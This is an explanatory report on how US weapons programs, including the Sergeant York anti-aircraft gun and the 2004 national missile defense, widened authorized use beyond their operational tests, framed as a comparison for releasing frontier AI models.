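# From easy tests to harder threats: how weapons programs widen authorized use, and what that means for releasing frontier AI

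## How the Pentagon decides what a weapon may be used against

In operational testing, ordinary troops try out a weapon in realistic combat conditions before the military buys it in large numbers. In the United States, the armed services run these trials and a small civilian office in the Pentagon evaluates them. Both the office and its head are called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Testers cannot shoot at a real enemy in peacetime, so they shoot at stand-ins, which tend to be slower, fewer or simpler than the weapons they represent.

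The US Navy, for example, currently tests its defenses against supersonic anti-ship missiles on the GQM-163, a supersonic drone. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the drone cannot yet fly the evasive maneuvers typical of such missiles, or the steep dives that some of them make. Crews at sea rely on the same defenses against missiles that do both. Shooting down the drone is evidence that the defenses work against the flight paths it can fly, but much weaker evidence that they work against the others.

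A weapon's authorized use is the set of missions, users and opponents for which officials have approved it. A threat class is a group of opponents that make similar demands on a weapon, such as short-range missiles without decoys. Programs often widen authorized use from a threat class they have tested the weapon against to one they have not. Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar choice when they release a model to the public after testing it with a few users under controlled conditions.

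### From first trials to full production

Engineers first run developmental tests to learn whether a design works, often under controlled conditions and with the manufacturer's staff at hand. The operational test follows, with production-like equipment and ordinary crews. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions" to establish whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. Roughly, a weapon is effective if a unit equipped with it can carry out its mission, and suitable if it is reliable, safe and available enough to keep in service.

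Before the operational test, the manufacturer usually begins low-rate initial production, a small batch that supplies the testers and starts up the production line. Under the U.S. Code, a major program may not go beyond that batch until it has completed its initial operational test. In December 2017, Congress extended the rule to elements of the ballistic missile defense system.

No operational test of a major program may begin until the director has approved the plan in writing, including its funding. The director also sets how many weapons the program must buy for testing. During the test, the contractor's employees may do only the jobs they would do in combat. Afterwards the director must report an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may not make its final decision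 on full production until the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defense committees have that report.

But the director cannot approve or block a weapon. The law requires a report, and an unfavorable one still meets that requirement. The director is the Secretary's principal adviser on operational testing, can give the Secretary views without anyone else's approval, and is independent of the officials who buy weapons. Those officials, the services and the Secretary decide which weapons to produce and field, and commanders decide what to use them against.

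Congress also tied the director's opinion to the hardware tested, not to the opponents it faced in the test. A missile that has beaten only slow targets can be found "effective," and nothing in that section of the law stops a service from relying on it against fast ones. If the difference in speed matters, the director has to spell it out, and someone has to read that explanation.

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) in 1983, amid complaints that the services tested weapons neither thoroughly nor realistically. In one notorious case, the Pentagon approved the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after tests against easy targets, then cancelled it after tests against realistic ones. The office's early record was poor. *Weapons Testing* (1988), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined six conventional weapons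 that had reached full production by the end of fiscal 1987. It concluded that test results tended to look better than performance in combat was likely to be. Every DOT&E report to Congress that the auditors reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and the errors consistently made the weapon look better. In three of the six production decisions, the auditors found no sign that the office had any effect except to support the decision. The report covered only six cases, and the office had no permanent director until April 1985. The auditors thought the Pentagon was failing to carry out the law and saw no need to change it.

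Congress also allowed for early fielding, which means putting a system into operational use before its operational testing is complete. If the Pentagon decides to use a major program this way before the full-production decision, the director must report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. The statute therefore lets the Pentagon use the weapons it already has before the test is complete, although it limits how many more it may build.

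Early fielding has limited the test data available to DOT&E. In fiscal 2025 the office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, and the first cause it listed for the shortfalls was a lack of operational testing before early fielding. In ten of that year's 28 evaluation reports, early fielding and early tests had produced too little data to fully judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability. DOT&E could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years, though 11 systems are too few to establish a decline.

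### What stands in for the enemy

A surrogate target is a drone, missile or torpedo that stands in for an enemy weapon in a test. It is threat-representative if it resembles the real weapon closely enough, in the features that matter, for the test result to apply to that weapon. Which features matter depends on the defense being tested. A radar-guided interceptor needs a target with the right radar reflection, while a heat-seeking one needs the right infrared signature, so a target suitable for testing one may not suit the other.

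When no test target can adequately represent a threat, programs use simulation. Officials accredit a model for a stated purpose after comparing it with real test data. The accreditation covers only that purpose, so a model accredited for single missiles at medium altitude needs further work before it can be used for a dozen missiles flying just above the sea.

DOT&E's *Test Limitations* uses an invented weapon, the Sea Shark, to show program offices how to declare such limits. The Sea Shark is a ship-launched missile that homes on radar energy reflected from its target, with support from the Neptune Combat System, which is also fictional. In the example, the Navy wants to know whether the two can protect the other ships of a carrier group, whether they can protect their own ship at the same time, and whether the missiles will still launch and fly reliably after long storage on board.

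In its sample text for developmental tests, DOT&E lists ten ways the targets do not fully represent real anti-ship missiles, from radar reflection to countermeasures (anything an attacker adds to defeat a defense). It singles out speed and altitude profile, where the difference is large enough that the target may not stress the Sea Shark as the real threat would, so the test results may not be relevant. The plan is to simulate the Sea Shark against every expected speed and altitude, check the simulation against test shots, and buy a better target.

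The sample text for operational tests declares three further limits:

- The program has too few missiles for a second shot. If a target survives the first Sea Shark, the crew can only pretend to fire again.
- The Sea Shark must defend against several missiles at once, but the range cannot launch and track several at once.
- No missile will have spent a representative time in a ship's launch cell. The Navy will not know the steady levels of reliability and availability until missiles have been in storage for a year.

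To address these limits, the plan calls for simulating second shots and large raids at first, and for estimating the effects of storage from accelerated aging of parts. Further tests are planned for after the range is upgraded and production missiles are available.

This is a good model for declaring limits, but the remedies are weaker than they look. The Navy is to validate the simulation with results from the initial operational test, then use it to predict what happens in large raids and second engagements, which the initial test could not include. The comparison can show that the simulation gets single engagements right, but not that the combat system keeps its tracks apart when eight missiles arrive together. The fleet is still to base its interim tactics on the simulation's predictions.

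Ballistic missiles, which coast on an arc after their engines burn out, are usually grouped into threat classes by range. Range matters to a defender largely because it determines speed. On the path that takes the least energy, ignoring air drag and the earth's rotation, the speed *v* at the end of powered flight is given by *v*² = 2*gR* × *s*/(1 + *s*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *R* is the earth's radius, and *s* is the sine of half the angle that the flight spans as seen from the earth's center. The warhead comes back down at about the same speed.

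| Class | Range | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range | under 1,000 km | up to 3.0 km/s |
| Medium-range | 1,000 to 3,000 km | up to 4.9 km/s |
| Intermediate-range | 3,000 to 5,500 km | up to 6.1 km/s |
| Intercontinental | over 5,500 km | 7.2 km/s for a range of 10,000 km |

A warhead on a 10,000 km flight carries nearly six times as much energy per kilogram as one on a 1,000 km flight, and a defender has to start earlier and react faster. Long-range missiles also spend most of their flight above the atmosphere, where a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, so the defense has to tell the real warhead from decoys and debris, a problem called discrimination. A test against a short-range missile without decoys gives little evidence that the defense can do this.

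### Six arguments for going beyond the tests

Programs repeatedly make six arguments for using a weapon against threats they have not tested it on. Most of these are reasons for acting without evidence about the harder threat, and they can be good reasons if certain conditions hold.

The simplest argument for widening a weapon's authorized use is that some capability is better than none. This argument figured in the decision to field a national missile defense in 2004, and it is hard to dismiss, because a commander with no defense will gladly take a poor one. But it is sound only if there is reason to think the weapon has some capability against the new threat, the money has no better use, and the people who rely on the weapon know how weak it is. Suppose a defense stops one missile in five. A president who knows this is better off with the defense, but one who believes it stops nine in ten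 may take risks in a crisis that leave the country worse off.

Programs also argue that they will make the tests harder as they prove each step. This is sensible engineering, since a failure against a simple target is easier to diagnose than a failure against a hard one. But it justifies wider use only if that use is authorized after the weapon passes the harder tests. Those tests need dates, money and available targets, and someone has to be able to hold the weapon back if a test fails or never takes place. The Sea Shark plan puts the live test of a second shot "at the earliest opportunity" once production missiles are available, by which time the fleet may well be relying on them. A shortage of suitable targets often delays testing. DOT&E noted that the Missile Defense Agency, which develops US defenses against ballistic and hypersonic missiles, flew a hypersonic target in a flight mission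 for the first time in fiscal 2025.

Another argument is that simulation bridges the gap between the tests and the threat. This argument at least offers evidence to examine, and DOT&E itself accepts that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible. But Congress does not let an assessment based exclusively on computer modeling or simulation count as the operational test that a major program must complete. To rely on simulation, a program needs live data from conditions close to those in which it wants to use the model, and sound models of the enemy's weapons as well as its own. Both are scarce. According to DOT&E, recent programs for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated. In fiscal 2025, the office rejected only two planning documents, one test plan and one master plan, both because the programs lacked the resources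 to check their simulations.

Urgency can justify accepting a risk, since an enemy may already have the missile while the test range may need three more years, but it doesn't show that the weapon works. The argument from urgency is sound when the threat is real and near, when the weapon can arrive in time to matter, and when testing continues after fielding with a real chance of changing how commanders use the weapon. Without that last condition, the emergency measure becomes permanent, because the program already has the approval it needed the test to get.

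Combat tests a weapon against a real enemy in unscripted engagements, but only under the conditions that enemy chose. Stopping many short-range rockets is not direct evidence that a defense can stop faster missiles with decoys. Combat results support wider use only if the opponents in the war belong to the same threat class as those in the proposed use, or to a harder one. The military also needs a record of what came in, what the defenders fired at and what got through, and someone outside the program should compile it. Wreckage does not always show whether an interceptor destroyed the warhead or only the empty body of the missile.

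Last, officials can approve a system with caveats. DOT&E does this with test documents, which in fiscal 2025 it commonly approved on the condition that programs, for example, test all intended capabilities or cover arctic and tropical environments. A caveat works if it is specific, reaches the person who decides on use, and stays in force until testing justifies removing it. A ship's captain can act on "not yet tested against more than one missile at a time", but not on a general warning about limited data. Someone also has to check later whether the program met the condition, which takes staff.

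### The office since May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. His reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, were that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, reported from unnamed sources that the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, had helped trigger the order.

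The office later regained some civilian posts and had 45 authorized by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Meanwhile, the number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. The cuts don't account for all of that drop. Some programs had finished testing, the services had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed oversight.

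GAO reported on June 30, 2026, that the office had lost capacity to oversee its remaining programs. The office's action officers, the staff who follow individual weapons, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. They thought weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

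They also worried that the services could avoid operational testing by using the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for prototyping and fielding weapons without many of the usual steps. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these efforts.

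This account of the risk comes from people whose office had just lost most of its staff, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault. But a smaller testing office is less likely to find such a fault, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that there are none.

Outsiders can now check less of the Pentagon's weapons testing than they could before. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E took down the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that has archived them. By the end of August, readers needed a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official explained that adversaries could use AI tools on the reports to build detailed profiles of US military vulnerabilities. The concern is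 reasonable, since a list of what a defense has never faced is useful to an attacker. But Congress had already weighed it, and requires an unclassified version whenever the annual report is classified or controlled, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter of protest to Hegseth.

Hegseth made the Pentagon's case for speed in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is that a weapon still in testing protects nobody, and that delay can harm troops as surely as a defect can. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), published that December, partly supports this. It notes that problems found during testing had contributed to delays, and that leading companies deliver complex products quickly by testing early and repeatedly. Pentagon policy for the acquisition routes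 that receive most of the money largely did not reflect those practices. But the report recommends bringing testers in sooner and keeping them involved, which is difficult with a third of the testing posts. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. All 13 were still open in March 2026.

DOT&E itself now favors faster testing. In its March 2026 report, it promised to reduce or even eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from a weapon's whole life. That could save months of duplicate trials and expose faults while they are still cheap to fix. It also means that more of the evidence for a weapon will come from controlled conditions, and in the same report DOT&E listed the lack of operational context in developmental tests among the limitations it found that year.

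## The Sergeant York gun, approved on easy targets and cancelled on realistic ones

In 1980, to save time, the US Army combined developmental and operational testing of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The gun was to travel with tank divisions and protect them from Soviet helicopters and ground-attack planes. It had a crew of three and carried two 40 mm cannon on the chassis of an older tank. A radar adapted from the F-16 fighter found the targets, and a computer aimed the cannon. The Army planned to buy 614 of the guns for $4.04 billion to replace the Vulcan, a simpler 20 mm gun.

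Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All* describes the Soviet Mi-24 helicopter, which could rise briefly above the terrain and launch a missile, as a particular worry. (DIVAD, for "division air defense", was the gun's earlier name.) The Army also wanted the gun to work in any weather, which required heavy automation.

### Production before testing

The program began in February 1977, and the Army planned to have the gun ready for combat by October 1983, about six and a half years later. Seven other large Army weapons of the period took nearly 12 years on average, according to the General Accounting Office's *Sergeant York* (1986).

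To save time, the Army gave two companies, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, 29 months to build competing prototypes from proven parts. Officials largely kept away, apart from a two-day design review every quarter. They set 12 firm requirements and let the companies trade off 43 others to cut costs. Ford, for example, left out night vision. The Army would choose a winner after one short test, and that company would fix the gun's faults while production started. Only later would the Army test durability, cold-weather operation and electromagnetic interference, and fully evaluate how well the gun protected a larger force in combat.

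The Army knew this was risky and negotiated some protection. Ford's contract fixed the prices of three yearly batches of guns and required the company to correct design faults at its own expense. Both terms helped control costs, but the contract tied each batch to a calendar date rather than a test result, so officials who waited for better evidence risked losing a good price. The warranty covered only the contract's technical specifications, measured under controlled conditions, so Ford would owe nothing if the gun met them and then failed under realistic battle conditions.

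A similar strategy worked for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which the Army fielded in just over six years. That weapon has no radar and does not fire at moving targets, so it was much easier to build. The Army also scheduled an operational test of production launchers before the decision on full production, whereas the original Sergeant York plan put the equivalent test after that decision.

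### The first targets flew straight

In January 1980, GAO advised that General Dynamics and Ford both develop their guns further before the Army chose between them. The two prototypes competed from June to November 1980. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), a hostile account by a journalist who had followed the gun for two years, reported that the target drones flew only in straight lines. It reported 19 hits for General Dynamics and nine for Ford, all of Ford's against helicopters. GAO did not publish a score, but it found that both prototypes had numerous shortcomings and still needed considerable development. The Army chose Ford in May 1981.

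A plane flying straight is much easier to hit, because the gun's computer has to aim at where the target will be when the shell arrives. Suppose the shell takes four seconds to reach a plane flying at 450 knots. If the pilot begins a 3 g turn as the gun fires, the plane ends up about 230 meters from the predicted point. The Sergeant York's shells burst within several feet of a target, so they would miss by a wide margin.

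The Army did not dispute this. Lieutenant General James Maloney, who headed the program, told Washington Monthly that no computer could handle a "jinking" (swerving) target. One of his aides said the Army had determined that Soviet planes would not take evasive action, and that helicopters would be the gun's main targets.

A follow-up test, from November 1981 to January 1982, was supposed to confirm that Ford had fixed the faults found in the competition. GAO's Henry Connor (1984) later told a Senate committee that Ford had not fixed them. Army and Pentagon officials still supported production, arguing that the gun met most performance requirements and that development had progressed far enough. In May 1982 the Army ordered the first 50 guns.

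The Army's test agencies then stopped a seven-month reliability and durability test because the prototype was not fit for testing. Pentagon officials said that constant testing had nearly worn out some of the prototype's parts and that it lacked features of the production model. Connor also described a durability test in which the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles, but fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles. The data sheet for Congress noted only that there had been fewer "events" than planned. In fiscal 1983 the Army ordered another 96 guns.

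### Radar reflectors and the charge of rigging

Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984, about five months late. The Pentagon's head of research and engineering told the Army not to order the third batch until it had tested the gun realistically. That summer the Army ran a five-day "limited test" of three production guns at Fort Bliss, Texas.

According to Connor, Army testers observed that the crews did well and that the guns hit moving targets. The guns also engaged several aircraft at once, with and without electronic jamming. The testers listed shortcomings in reliability, keeping up with tanks, and performance against jamming at longer distances. GAO later called the results inconclusive because the conditions were not realistic enough and the numbers were too small. In a separate test that year, Ford itself said it had not yet met some specifications, including the one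 for the chance of hitting planes that did not maneuver.

Washington Monthly went much further. It called the Fort Bliss test rigged and quoted an unnamed Pentagon radar expert who described it as "a total fraud". The magazine reported that the Army had fitted a helicopter drone with a lens that strengthens radar reflections, but the gun still could not find the drone. The gun hit it after the Army raised the number of lenses to four, according to the magazine.

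Army officers replied that Soviet attack helicopters were larger than the drone, so the drone needed a stronger reflection to represent them. This is a legitimate reason to use reflectors, since a target that is harder to see than the real threat also makes a test unrealistic. The dispute is over how much reflection the Army added. The expert said it was many times more than the difference in size required, but the exact test results were classified, and the magazine gave no measurements.

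The strength of the reflectors matters a good deal. In clear air, the distance at which a radar can detect a target grows with the fourth root of the strength of the target's reflection, so a reflection 16 times too strong doubles the distance. Near the ground, a stronger reflection also helps the target stand out from trees and hills. Officials familiar with the gun's tests told Stars and Stripes (1985), the military newspaper, that its software could never separate low-flying targets, especially hovering helicopters, from that background, so overly strong reflectors would have hidden one of the gun's main weaknesses.

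The magazine described a lone drone with no jamming, but Connor reported that the test included jamming and multiple targets. The magazine may have described only part of the test.

Representative Denny Smith of Oregon, a former fighter pilot, watched tapes of the gun's tests and also accused the Army of blowing up target drones to give a false impression of success, according to Stars and Stripes' *Problems with antiaircraft gun reported* (1985). Army officials answered that they had destroyed the drones because the drones had strayed outside the safety zone.

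GAO documented unrealistic tests, production orders placed before the evidence supported them, and reports to Congress that left out shortfalls. It did not accuse the Army of rigging anything, and its findings do not depend on whether anyone meant to deceive.

Some of the best-known stories about the gun are doubtful. Adam (1987) warned in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that not all of them were necessarily true, citing reports that the gun had swung toward a reviewing stand full of officers and that its radar had mistaken a latrine fan for a helicopter. Defense Media Network places the fan episode in the final round of tests, but Washington Monthly had printed it before those tests began.

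### The 1985 tests

In September 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put off further production until the Army completed new tests, which cost $54 million according to Time. Congress authorized money for more guns on the condition that Weinberger certify that the weapon "meets or exceeds the performance specifications of its contract".

The first set of tests, from December 1984 to May 1985, checked those specifications. The gun met 141 of the 163 that the Army tested. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including those in reliability, identifying incoming objects and surviving certain countermeasures.

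The operational test ran from April to June 1985 and was the first attempt to assess the gun in a realistic battle. At Fort Hunter Liggett in California, troops fought mock battles using lasers instead of live ammunition, while pilots playing the Soviet side attacked from the air. The troops advanced, retreated and marched by road, both day and night, sometimes under jamming. In a separate phase, crews fired live rounds at drones.

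The mock battles produced 51 valid 30-minute trials. Sergeant Yorks took part in 29 of them, according to *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)* (Babbitt, Seven and Muckler, 1989), a later study for the Army. The Army had decided beforehand to count the gun as effective if friendly losses to air attack were 27 to 36 percent lower than with the Vulcan.

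The gun shot down few helicopters, and the force it was protecting suffered heavy losses. Pilots could hover up to six kilometers away, while the gun could reach only four. It also broke down often, as the figures in GAO's report show:

| Measure | Required | Result in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures, whole gun | 37 | 21 |
| Hours between failures, power and drive system | 260 | 36 |
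| Share of time available for operations | 90% | 64% at best |
| Average repair time | 0.5 to 1 hour | 2 hours |

The Army's testers estimated that availability would fall to 33 percent if they counted time spent waiting for parts and paperwork.

Babbitt and colleagues analyzed 271 engagements from 15 of the trials and found that crews usually tracked targets by hand instead of using the fastest automatic mode, in which the turret could swing around suddenly and dangerously. Crews were thus avoiding the automation that was supposed to justify the gun's cost. The sample covers only engagements in which the crew fired, so it cannot show how often crews failed to fire.

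Army evaluators disagreed about the results. The Army's experimentation center thought 51 trials were too few for firm conclusions and gave more weight to the roughly 1,200 chances Sergeant York crews had to engage aircraft. It judged the gun ineffective. The operational test agency excluded trials in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, and found that the gun had met the standard for reducing losses. The Army's official position was that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan but ineffective against distant hovering helicopters. The Pentagon later told GAO that the center's report had been a quick early look, and that the Army had better data by the time it settled its position.

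DOT&E, then less than two years old, examined the same data. It agreed that the gun was better than the Vulcan but judged the improvement marginal and the protection inadequate. The Army's standard compared the gun with an outdated weapon, so a gun could meet it and still leave the troops it defended exposed.

Under Secretary of the Army James Ambrose objected that a gun with a range of four kilometers obviously could not hit anything at six. He told Stars and Stripes that the Army had considered the long-range threat largely theoretical, since Soviet pilots would struggle to hit targets at that distance in the hills and cloud of Europe. Ambrose had overseen the gun's development at Ford Aerospace, but Washington Monthly, otherwise scathing about the gun, also thought critics had exaggerated the range at which Soviet helicopters would fight. Pentagon officials overruled the Army because they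 regarded six kilometers as the range of the current threat. If Ambrose was right, the mock battles were harder on the gun than a real war would have been, but that does not explain its breakdowns.

On August 22, 1985, officials gave Weinberger options ranging from cancellation to buying the next 117 guns. He cancelled the program five days later. He said the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons and was not worth the additional cost (The Christian Science Monitor, *DIVAD gun gets the axe*, 1985).

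### What the late decision saved and cost

Ford had delivered 64 guns by then, according to GAO, out of 146 on order and 614 planned. Most accounts put the money spent at about $1.8 billion, or $28 million per gun delivered. Los Angeles Times (1986) reported $1.2 billion, citing the officials administering the contract, and the sources do not explain the difference. Weinberger said cancellation would save $3 billion.

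The 1985 test worked as a release gate because money for more guns depended on the result and an office outside the Army judged it. The Army had not yet ordered 468 of the planned guns, and it never did. The new law requiring DOT&E's report before full production came too late to govern this program, but Weinberger chose to wait for the test and to accept DOT&E's assessment over the Army's.

Congress's own condition for certifying the gun was weaker. Ford could have fixed all 22 specification failures under its warranty, and Weinberger could then have certified the gun even though it still could not reach a helicopter six kilometers away.

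The realistic tests that led to the gun's cancellation came in the fourth year of production. The Army needed some production guns for such tests, but far fewer than the 146 it had ordered. It used three in the limited test and planned to use five in the test of specifications. GAO had urged caution in earlier reports, and the Pentagon had replied that the technical risks did not justify a delay and that keeping to the schedule would save money. The realistic tests cost about three percent of the $1.8 billion.

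The Army also lost time. When the program was cancelled after eight years, the Army still had no replacement for the Vulcan, which it kept in service for another nine years. The Congressional Budget Office wrote that the cancellation threw the Army's plans for forward air defense "into disarray". A year later, the Army announced a new mix of guns and missiles, with contracts it expected to exceed $1 billion a year, Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

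## The decision to field national missile defense in 2004

On December 16, 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding a defense against long-range missiles in 2004. Its core was the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which had failed an intercept test five days earlier. The system had hit its target in five of eight attempts, all under much easier conditions than a real attack. Weinberger had waited for a realistic test before deciding on the Sergeant York, but Bush gave his order before the missile defense had undergone any operational test. The Pentagon planned none before the system went on duty.

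### How the system hits a warhead in space

The interceptor is a rocket that carries a small craft called a kill vehicle, which has infrared sensors and thrusters but no explosive. The kill vehicle destroys a warhead by ramming it in the midcourse phase, while the warhead coasts above the atmosphere. Gronlund, Wright and Young (2001), in *An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program*, describe the steps and give the Pentagon's timeline for a successful test on July 14, 2001:

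1. Satellites detect the heat of the missile's exhaust. In the test this took less than 35 seconds.
2. An early-warning radar tracks the missile. After its engines burn out, at three minutes, it releases the warhead and any decoys. Together with the spent rocket stage and debris, these form the target cluster.
3. Computers predict the cluster's path and work out when and where to launch the interceptor.
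4. A more precise radar, known as an X-band radar, searches the predicted area, tracks the separate objects and tries to pick out the warhead. In the test it found the cluster after about 17 minutes and the warhead a minute and a half later.
5. The interceptor takes off (at 21 minutes 34 seconds in the test) and releases the kill vehicle, which works out its orientation from the stars and receives updates on the target by radio.
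6. The kill vehicle turns its sensors toward the cluster and can then receive no more updates. In the test it saw the cluster 94 seconds before impact, chose the warhead 31 seconds before impact, and steered into it.

DOT&E expected the kill vehicle's biggest challenge to be picking out the warhead, because space has no air to separate light decoys from heavy warheads. Air slows an object at the rate *ρv*²*CA*/2*m*, where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the object's speed, *C* a number that depends on its shape, *A* its frontal area and *m* its mass. A balloon with the size and shape of a warhead but a hundredth of its mass therefore slows a hundred times as fast. Above the atmosphere *ρ* is practically zero, and gravity accelerates both objects equally, so they coast together. The air separates them when they reenter the atmosphere, but a midcourse interceptor has to hit the warhead before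 then.

The kill vehicle cannot tell the objects apart by shape either. Its sensor is a grid of 256 by 256 elements, according to Wright (2019) in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*. If the sensor sees one degree of sky, as Wright assumes, each element covers a patch about 48 meters wide at a distance of 700 kilometers and about one meter wide at 16 kilometers. A two-meter warhead therefore appears as a point of light until a second or two before impact. By then it is too late to switch to another object, which may be kilometers away, because even a kill vehicle that could accelerate sideways at 4 g would move only 20 meters in one second.

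To tell warheads from decoys, the kill vehicle has to compare the flicker of each point of light, and its brightness in several infrared bands, with stored predictions. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defense at Lockheed, told GAO's auditors that warheads and decoys probably do differ in the infrared (*Missile Defense*, 2002). But he thought that telling them apart reliably depended on predicting those differences accurately, and the attacker controls what the objects look like. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) described how an attacker could disguise the warhead as a decoy instead of building decoys that look like warheads.

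Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the program, replied that countermeasures are easier on paper than in practice. At a House hearing in September 2000, he argued that credible, sophisticated ones are costly and hard to develop, and that no country could trust them without testing. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to a defense that has never been tested against countermeasures. *Missile Defense Program Under Excessive Pressure, Pentagon Report Says* (Boese, 2000) reports that the national intelligence officer Robert Walpole told senators that countries developing missiles could have countermeasures ready by the time they flight-tested the missiles. In a Pentagon program, young engineers and officers with no special training in missile defense built countermeasures from published literature and commercial parts, and DOT&E judged the results realistic and challenging.

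### From a group of decoys to one balloon

The program first flew two competing sensors past a mock warhead and a varied group of decoys, without trying to hit anything. Boeing's sensor flew in June 1997 and Raytheon's in January 1998. Wright says that in these tests the kill vehicle could not tell some of the objects from the warhead.

Boeing and its subcontractor TRW, which wrote the software, reported that their 1997 data let them identify the warhead. GAO found that nobody had independently verified this. The sensor had not cooled properly and often detected targets where there were none, and the companies based their claim of success on about a third of the sensor's signals. A team of outside scientists judged the software well designed, but worked from data the companies had already processed. Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW had fired, sued the company for fraud. GAO found no fraud,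 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, and the Pentagon called the matter irrelevant because it had since chosen Raytheon's design.

The program then cut the decoys for its first intercept tests to a single large balloon. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, alleged that the aim was to hide the sensor's weakness. Program officials told GAO they had followed the advice of an independent panel under Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general. The panel thought hitting a warhead at all was hard enough without adding decoys to the early tests. This was sensible advice for a first attempt, and GAO's account of a long internal debate makes the officials' explanation credible. But according to Wright, the program never brought back the decoys that had proved difficult.

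### The intercept attempts

The agency called each trial an Integrated Flight Test, or IFT. The table follows Wright and Gronlund and colleagues, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the program. It relies on GAO for the cause of the December 2002 failure.

| Test | Date | Decoys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFT-3 | October 2, 1999 | One 2.2 m balloon | Hit |
| IFT-4 | January 18, 2000 | One 2.2 m balloon | Miss: a blocked cooling line disabled the infrared sensors |
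| IFT-5 | July 8, 2000 | One 2.2 m balloon, which did not inflate properly | Miss: the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster |
| IFT-6 | July 14, 2001 | One 1.7 m balloon | Hit |
| IFT-7 | December 3, 2001 | One 1.7 m balloon | Hit |
| IFT-8 | March 15, 2002 | One 1.7 m and two 0.6 m balloons | Hit |
| IFT-9 | October 14, 2002 | Same as IFT-8 | Hit |
| IFT-10 | December 11, 2002 | Test ended too early for them to matter | Miss: the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster |
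| IFT-13C | December 15, 2004 | Test ended too early for them to matter | Miss: the interceptor had a problem early in the test |

The hits were a real achievement, since the kill vehicle and the warhead met at 7.4 kilometers per second. None of the misses came from choosing the wrong object. In two of them, the kill vehicle failed to separate from a temporary booster that the agency did not intend to field, so those failures may have made the system look worse than it was. In most other ways, the tests made interception easier.

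The 2.2-meter balloon appeared about six times as bright as the warhead to the kill vehicle. In the first test, this helped the kill vehicle find the warhead. A faulty guidance unit had left it pointing the wrong way, and it detected the bright balloon first, then the warhead nearby. DOT&E thought it would probably have found the warhead anyway, by way of the spent rocket stage. The two small balloons added in 2002 were only a third to half as bright as the warhead, so they added objects to the scene but didn't make the warhead much harder to pick out.

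The defense also knew in advance what each object would look like. When the balloon failed to inflate in IFT-5, Kadish remarked on camera, "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect." The kill vehicle never separated, so nobody learned how serious the problem was. In IFT-6, the warhead and the balloon appear to have been lined up along the kill vehicle's line of sight. They were more than five kilometers apart but looked about one kilometer apart, so the sensor could watch both until late in the approach. Wright has no such data for the other tests.

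The most disputed aid was a position beacon on the warhead. In all eight attempts up to 2002, the defense aimed the interceptor using position data from a satellite-navigation (GPS) receiver or a radio beacon on the target. Kadish gave two main reasons for this. The target flew from California toward Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, with no early-warning radar along the way, so a radar in Hawaii followed the beacon instead. Engineers also needed an exact record of the target's position for safety and later analysis. Another program official said the software could not yet handle a track of a whole cluster, which was all the early-warning radar in California could supply.

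Kadish insisted that none of this equipment helped the kill vehicle find or hit the target in the final stages. That may be true of the last minute or so, but the beacon had already made that minute easier. Gronlund and colleagues reported that in IFT-6 the beacon apparently let the defense predict the point of impact to within 400 meters. The kill vehicle needs a sideways speed of about four meters per second to correct an error of that size in 94 seconds. A real defense that had not yet picked out the warhead would have to aim at the whole cluster, which could be tens of kilometers across. Shifting the kill vehicle's path by 10 kilometers in the same time would require more than 100 meters per second.

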